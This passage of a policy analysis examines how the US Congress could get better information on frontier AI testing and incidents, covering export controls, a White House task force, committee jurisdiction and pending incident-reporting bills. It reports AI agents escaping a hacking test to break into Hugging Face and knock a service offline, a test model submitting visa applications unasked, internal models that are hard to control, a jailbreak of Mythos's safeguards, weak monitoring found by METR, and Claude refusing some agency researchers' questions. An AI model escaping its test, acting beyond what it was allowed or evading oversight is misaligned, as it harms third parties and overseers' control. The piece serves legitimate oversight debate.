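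Lutnick relied on export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department restrict technology that a foreign military's intelligence services might use. Treating access to a model as an export was new, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The same article cites reports that another American company had warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic called this a "narrow potential jailbreak" and said that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether the order was proportionate without seeing the technical finding.

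The Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept the right to reconsider the decision. OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Altman said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

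Companies now have a strong reason to volunteer for testing, since the government has shown that it can shut off a product overnight. But that pressure depends on who holds office and how they feel about a particular company. An agency that gets access through a private agreement can lose it through another, and no one has to tell Congress about either agreement.

### The pledge and the task force

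After the summer's hacks, the White House asked AI companies for promises, and on 29 September Trump and industry leaders signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence", the President's preferred term for AI. They included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

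Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that the accord recommends. A company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. The outside audits would be a real improvement if companies let the auditors see enough, but the findings would go to the board, and none of the four layers requires a report to an agency or to Congress.

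On 4 October, Trump named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael, who runs technology policy at the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

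The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that industry would remain the main manager of AI risk. The President's science advisers will write a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". Sacks, who co-chairs the group, will lead the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*.

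Michael's job could be the most useful one for Congress. He is designing a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that task force leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and that their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*, so it would have to get the reports by agreement or by using powers that agencies already have.

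Committees may find this group easier to question than most White House panels. Presidents often resist letting their personal advisers testify, but Clayton, Ferguson, Michael and Kupor all have agency jobs for which they regularly answer to Congress. A committee could ask Michael how many incidents companies had reported without first having to win a dispute over whether the task force must testify.

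### A "supply chain risk" that the Pentagon uses

Anthropic would be sending those reports to an official whose department has designated the company a supply chain risk. The dispute began with a $200 million contract that Anthropic signed in July 2025. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the designation on 3 March under two laws.

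Anthropic won its challenge to one designation but not the other. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Hegseth had misused 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers the risk of an "adversary" compromising a military system. The judge also found that he had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

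On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers risks from "any person", so the majority didn't require hostile intent. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malice.

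One part of the government worried that Anthropic's model refused too much, while another had apparently acted in June because the model's refusals were too easy to get around. Both complaints could be fair, since a model can refuse to help a soldier and still help a criminal who gets around its safeguards. But it is hard for the company to satisfy both departments by changing the same safeguards.

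The surviving designation lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts. By itself it doesn't explain why CISA, a civilian agency, lacked Mythos, but it could make other agencies and their contractors nervous. The Pentagon had set a 30 September deadline for ending all its dealings with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Public accounts don't make clear whether the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept Mythos after that date or got access to later versions, and this is probably the most important question Congress could ask about the dispute. In mid-November, the designation remained in force and Anthropic was still challenging the appeals court's ruling.

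### Which committees oversee which agency?

A member who wants to know why CISA didn't have Mythos would have to ask several committees' worth of officials. CISA could describe its requests, but the Pentagon knows how it applied the designation, and Commerce knows what it agreed with Anthropic in June. Congress divides responsibility for them roughly like this:

| Executive body | Main House committees | Main Senate committees |
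|---|---|---|
| CAISI and NIST | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| NSA | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Commerce's export-control bureau | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| Treasury, which leads the clearinghouse | Financial Services; Ways and Means | Banking; Finance |
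| FTC | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| National Cyber Director | Oversight; Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |

At least five committees in each chamber can claim jurisdiction over some part of the testing framework. One advantage is that an agency that wins over one chair may still have to answer to another. But each committee tends to hear from the agency it oversees, and nobody is responsible for comparing what the agencies say. House Homeland Security has done the most public work on Mythos but has little direct authority over the NSA, which decides which models the framework covers.

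The intelligence committees are in the best position to get classified results because intelligence agencies must by law keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. It is debatable whether that duty covers tests of a commercial model. It plainly applies if the NSA tries Mythos against a foreign network, but if the agency uses the model to check its own computers for flaws, a lawyer could call that ordinary security work. The Armed Services committees can also ask for results, since they oversee the whole Pentagon.

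Fewer than one in ten members of Congress sit on an intelligence committee. Other members can ask to see classified material but may not get it, and many of their aides lack the clearance to read it for them. In May, Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic. They might have learned more from the NSA about Mythos's performance on secret networks.

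### The general and the company

General Rudd of the NSA told Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, about the security test in which Mythos broke into classified systems. Members of the House Homeland Security Committee heard about the model from Anthropic and watched the company's demonstration.

Rudd was a more independent source than Anthropic. He doesn't sell Mythos, and the finding that his own networks were vulnerable was embarrassing for him. But he also had an interest in a frightening result, which would help the NSA get the early access to models and the larger role in testing that it wanted. Anthropic had more to gain from members' reactions because it was seeking government customers and fighting the Pentagon's label.

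It is harder to say which source gave more detail. Members could watch Mythos work and question its developers, while Warner's public remark was one sentence long and omitted the test conditions. Warner may know the conditions but be unable to disclose them. Senators on his committee can also ask the NSA for its test records, and the NSA can't refuse as easily as a company that came voluntarily, because it depends on Congress for its budget.

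Anthropic's briefing reached more members of Congress, at least among those who attended, and they could discuss it afterwards. At least one senator received Rudd's information and had a good chance of getting the rest, but when people online misread Warner's remark, he couldn't correct them by publishing the test.

The obvious improvement would be for a committee to compare Anthropic's account with the NSA's. If Anthropic's staff said that Mythos needed a human to guide it and the NSA found that it didn't, a member who heard both would know to ask why they differed. There is no public evidence that any committee has done this.

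### The models that companies keep

Congress could learn little from Rudd or Anthropic's demonstration about models that a company doesn't intend to release. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to control in tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. Farrell (2026), in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, covered the same concerns. Some staff want to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Axios that this wouldn't make them safe. The Hugging Face attack is an example of the risk, since an internal model was behind most of it.

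The June order deals badly with models that a developer doesn't plan to release. A developer may ask the NSA to assess a model "under development", but the 30-day access period is tied to a planned release to partners, so without one it never starts. A developer could still offer access, and Anthropic's agreement with Commerce mentions future models. But the government may have the weakest claim to early access to the models most likely to worry a developer's own engineers.

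This also makes test results go out of date sooner. Suppose an agency finds that a public model can't break into a well-defended network, and a committee is reassured. If the same company uses a much stronger model internally, the committee is wrong about what the company can do, even though the finding is accurate. Members should at least ask each developer whether the government has tested its model that is most capable of hacking.

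### Should Congress leave the testing to agencies?

There is a good argument that Congress shouldn't test models itself. It pays the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration to employ people who can inspect aircraft and review the results of drug trials, and then asks whether they are doing it properly. The NSA can try a model on networks that no committee aide will ever see, and CAISI can repeat a test hundreds of times, so both know much more than a committee chair who has watched one demonstration.

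I'd-be-the-expert politics would also make the results worse, since members of each party would want a test that supported their bill.

But this argument only works if Congress can see what the agencies do. The aviation and drug regulators have legal powers and publish many of their decisions, whereas the framework for AI models is voluntary and secret. Britain's AISI publishes success rates and its own mistakes, so an American legislator outside the intelligence committees can probably learn more about OpenAI's hacking models from AISI than from any American test.

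The NSA needs particular scrutiny because it uses the models it assesses. At the June hearing, Matthew Guariglia warned that the agency could hold on to flaws the models find and use them for spying. The NSA may do both jobs honestly, but someone outside it has to check, and for classified work that mostly means the intelligence committees.

They could start by asking how many models developers have submitted since August, how many the NSA's director designated as covered, and how many days testers got with each. They could also ask whether any agency objected to a release and, if so, whether the company went ahead anyway. The answers wouldn't reveal any test questions, so agencies could give most of them to the other committees too.

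## What would give Congress better information?

Members of Congress proposed several bills in 2026 that would make AI companies tell the government more, but most of that information would go to an executive agency and Congress would see only part of it. A useful test of each proposal is whether Congress would have heard about the July break-in at Hugging Face sooner, or in more detail. The break-in suits this test because the public knows what OpenAI's staff noticed and roughly when.

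None of the House proposals below had become law by 5 December. Bills expire at the end of each Congress, so someone will have to reintroduce any that don't pass before 3 January.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Stage | Who would get incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | In two House committees since July; Trahan is revising it | Commerce within 72 hours; Congress gets anonymous yearly totals |
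| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Outline published on 19 November | Details depend on the bill text, which is still to come |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Moran (R) | Bill text dated 23 June | Commerce within 7 days; then congressional leaders and six committee chairs |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | In the House Homeland Security Committee since July | Department of Homeland Security within 15 days |

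### What would companies have to publish?

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a draft in June. They split it into smaller bills because as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over parts of it, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July, but none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, which has two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

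The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would make large developers publish how they test for catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They would also have to explain how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. With each new release, they would publish the results of their risk assessments.

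Under one clause, a developer could not knowingly "convey a false impression" in its release report, and doing so could cost it up to $1 million a day. This would help in cases like that of the hypothetical company that reported 3 successes in 200 runs with safeguards on but left out the 60 successes with safeguards off.

Release reports would have revealed little about the July attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of it. The bill also requires large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. OpenAI would have had to send at least one between late May, when its staff first saw agents reaching the internet, and late August. But breaking into one company falls far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe, so OpenAI might have left it out.

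Representatives Don Beyer (D-Virginia), Sara Jacobs (D-California) and Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) are working on the SAFE AI Act. Their outline would require companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, report incidents, and disclose how they use AI to do AI research autonomously. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. The sponsors are still asking for comments, so this is a good time to suggest that incident reports also go to congressional committees.

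A federal law could also reduce what Congress can learn, if it replaces stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois have their own rules for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was preparing a version in November that would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. The SAFE AI Act outline would also let states go further.

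### Should outsiders be able to insist on access?

METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows how much can depend on unpublished material. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough yet. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also saw examples that weren't in the public version, and these made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

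A member of Congress who read only the public version would therefore have thought the monitoring was better than it was. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But a company also has an interest in hiding its weaknesses, and a reader can't tell from a redaction which reason applied.

The FRONTIER Act would require companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, and it would have to disclose any important limits on its access. Smaller developers that had spent at least $1 billion would need a yearly audit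 of whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment after an incident. The government would probably have learned more about July from such an assessment than from METR's review of OpenAI, because OpenAI put its safeguards and its own investigation off limits to METR. But it might not have learned anything sooner, because a verifier that reports every six months wouldn't necessarily have been looking at the logs on 27 June.

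The Commerce Department and the Attorney General could read the unredacted reports, but the bill gives Congress no similar right. It exempts the reports from public-records requests, though that exemption doesn't allow an agency to withhold them from Congress. A committee chair could ask the Commerce Department for a copy or subpoena one. Writing Congress's access into the bill would be simpler.

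The verifier would also have a conflict of interest, because the company would choose it and presumably pay it. The bill requires rules on independence, and GAO would report every year on whether those rules were working.

Verifiers would need good tests as well as access. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its most important requirements, including outside audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* uses the same problem to argue for licensed verifiers. It says groups such as METR and Apollo depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and that a proper market would pay for better tests.

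Both are right about the hardest tests, such as whether a model would deceive its developer in a situation nobody has tried. But an auditor doesn't need new science to check whether a test environment is connected to the internet or what happened after a security alert, and those checks would have mattered more in July than the harder tests.

Some companies support mandatory rules. In June, Sam Altman promoted a national framework on Capitol Hill that included mandatory review of models, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. OpenAI urged Congress to build on state laws, including an Illinois law requiring outside audits that Anthropic also supported. The companies would still prefer one national rule to many different state ones. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that disclosure and outside audits already had support from both large developers and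 safety advocates.

Supporting audits in general doesn't commit a company to much. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it was unclear how much oversight companies would accept. A committee could ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether they would let the government choose the auditor and let Congress read the full report.

Other proposals would have the government do the testing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal programme partly to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights". Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was working in September on a bill that would require developers to test models with government experts. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years,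 according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

Andrew Garbarino wants the government to have early access to models like Mythos. Congress could then learn what the next public model can do, provided the testing agency shares its results. But access tied to a release, as in the June executive order, would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. To cover such models, a law would have to require access before a company starts using them internally.

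### How soon would Congress hear about an incident?

Under the two bills with the clearest reporting rules, the government could have learned about OpenAI's problem before the break-in, depending on when the reporting period started. The FRONTIER Act starts it when a developer has good reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" has happened, which includes "loss of control" of a model. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, lists more kinds of incidents, including a model trying to evade human oversight or get into systems without permission.

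| When the clock might have started | Report due under the FRONTIER Act | Report due under Moran's bill |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet, around 26 May | 29 May | 2 June |
| A security tool raised an alarm, 27 June | 30 June | 4 July |
| Agents knocked an internal service offline, 5 July | 8 July | 12 July |
| OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face, 20 July | 23 July | 27 July |

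The agents got into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. If what OpenAI's staff saw in May was enough to start the reporting period, the Commerce Department would have had a report more than five weeks before the break-in. If the period started on 20 July, the report could have arrived after OpenAI had told the public.

The FRONTIER Act doesn't define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued for a later date. Moran's bill would leave OpenAI less room to argue. The bill even covers near misses, in which serious harm was likely and only luck prevented it. It exempts behaviour that a test was meant to produce, but only if the model isn't in public use and wouldn't behave similarly if it were. OpenAI designed its test to make agents hack, not escape, so the exemption probably wouldn't have applied.

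Moran's bill would also make developers report dangerous abilities. If it had been law and the Commerce Department had designated Mythos as a covered model, Anthropic would have had to report this ability within seven days of realising how much the model could speed up serious cyberattacks, whether or not the company planned to release it. The government could then have known before the public announcement in April.

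Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would get much worse information than the Commerce Department. It would receive a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated incident data, starting by January 2028. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the incident reports themselves, so the attorney general of Texas could read OpenAI's report months before a House committee received a total that didn't name the company.

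Moran's bill would serve Congress better. The Commerce Department would have to inform the four party leaders and six committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It would have 30 days for other reports, although the wording seems to apply that deadline only to follow-up reports, probably by mistake. The list leaves out every ranking member and both homeland security committees, although the House committee watched Mythos attack a bank and a subcommittee of the Senate committee investigated OpenAI.

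The AI Kill Switch Act is mainly about shutting models down, but it would also produce incident reports. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Moran two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not cover the Hugging Face attack.

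A voluntary programme would add even less. The House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a national database of AI flaws, run by NIST. Common definitions would help researchers compare incidents, but the database would have included the May warning signs only if OpenAI had chosen to send them.

### Who would investigate?

An incident report gives the company's version, so someone needs the power to check it. Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department subpoena records and take sworn testimony, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. The department could use those powers only to check whether a company had followed the reporting law. Even with that limit, to decide whether OpenAI had reported on time, investigators would have to establish what its staff knew and when, which Congress still doesn't fully know.

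The Commerce Department isn't an ideal investigator, because it tests models through CAISI and made an agreement with Anthropic in June. If one of its tests had missed a problem, it would be investigating itself. Congress addressed a similar problem with plane crash investigations in 1974, when it separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation so that investigators could criticise the department's regulators. The board can subpoena evidence and publishes what it thinks caused a crash, but it doesn't punish anyone.

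An AI version could have collected the logs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the testing firm Irregular and published one account of the summer's incidents. Congress would have learned much more from that than from separate company replies. The account would probably have taken longer than a 72-hour report, so Congress would want both. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a broader agency like those that oversee nuclear energy and aviation, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. An agency that writes the rules has the same problem as the Commerce Department, since an investigation may show that its own rules failed.

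Employees can also correct a company's account. The June draft would have protected staff and contractors from retaliation for reporting "AI violations", which DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains as breaches of federal law or regulations related to AI. That might not have protected an OpenAI employee who told Congress about the agents in May, because it isn't clear that anyone had broken a federal law by then. Compulsory incident reporting would help, since hiding a reportable incident would be a violation. It would be simpler to protect anyone who honestly reports a serious safety risk.

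### What are the objections?

Eric Burlison, the Missouri Republican who wants to look for gaps in existing law first, told the December hearing that rules can take two or three years to develop and that the technology will probably look entirely different by then, as Johnson reported. This is a serious objection to parts of the FRONTIER Act. If the Act became law on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to write the rules for licensing verifiers. If it licensed the first verifier at the end of that year, companies could have until the end of 2028 to hire one.

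The bill also defines a frontier model as one trained with computing power above a set threshold. The Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, the law will not cover those models. Moran's bill avoids this problem by letting the department set thresholds based on what models can do.

Burlison's objection is weaker against incident reporting. A company can report losing control of a model, whatever kind of model it is, and the reporting channel would have to open within 180 days.

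Neil Chilson, the former FTC technologist who testified alongside Morgan Plummer, wants agencies to use existing law before Congress adds more. Reporting would help them decide what to investigate. But Moran's bill would stop prosecutors and regulators from using a company's report against it, except to enforce the reporting law or prevent harm. Otherwise, they would have to find the same facts elsewhere. Companies would probably report more honestly under that rule, but a bad actor could make an investigator's job harder by reporting first.

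Leaks are also a risk. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court later held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected him from prosecution for doing so. A member who read working attack code into the record could help criminals exploit a software flaw before anyone had fixed it. A government database of such code would also attract hackers.

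Most members don't need attack code, though. To oversee OpenAI, they needed to know when agents first reached the internet, how many did so and who decided to continue testing. Moran's bill requires the Commerce Department only to inform congressional leaders of each report, so the department could send those facts and keep the technical details for the people fixing the problem. The FRONTIER Act guards against leaks more than Congress needs it to, since even an anonymous yearly total must omit anything that would compromise a trade secret.

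### What can Democrats do in January?

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control on 3 January 2027. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is due to become Speaker. Chuck Schumer won re-election as Senate Democratic leader on 1 December.

Ranking members usually become chairs when their party wins a majority, though their colleagues still have to approve them. Zoe Lofgren of California has announced that she will seek the chair of the House Science Committee, which oversees CAISI (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). Bennie Thompson is in line for House Homeland Security and Jim Himes for House Intelligence. In the Senate, the likely chairs include Maria Cantwell at Commerce, Elizabeth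 Warren at Banking and Mark Warner at Intelligence.

Their plans don't all focus on AI developers. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*, Lofgren named AI as one of three priorities for legislation, but most of her oversight plans concerned cuts to federal science. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collected lawmakers' promises, and in late November many of them concerned Nvidia. Jeffries promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department's handling of chip exports. That investigation may be worth doing, but committee lawyers who spend all spring on it can't also read OpenAI's incident records.

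The change will also end Hawley's chairmanship, and with it his control over the OpenAI investigation. Andy Kim, his subcommittee's top Democrat, could continue it if he takes over. Otherwise the documents Hawley requested may never arrive.

Passing new laws will be harder than opening new investigations. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump could veto any bill they pass. But each chamber controls its own committees, so the House could create a select committee on AI without the approval of the Senate or the president. It could give the committee subpoena power and hire staff with technical training and security clearances. A select committee would be useful because at least five House committees now share responsibility for AI testing, and it could compare their evidence.

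Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select committee. Some incoming chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, supported a joint committee of both chambers but lost the leadership contest to Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. Sceptics can also point to earlier AI working groups, which produced proposals and roadmaps but no major law. A select committee with the power to investigate could be valuable even if it never wrote a bill.

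More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Beyer, Moran and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. They plan to respond quickly to incidents by calling their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. That could warn Congress early, but a caucus can't issue subpoenas, and some of its contacts will work for the company that had the incident.

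In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argued that government should evaluate systemic failures with a view to meaningful regulation. To do that for last summer's incidents, whichever committee investigates would need to request the same records from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Irregular, including records of who approved each test, what connected it to the internet and who received the first warning. The committee could then tell whether one contractor was careless or the whole industry needs better rules for dangerous tests.
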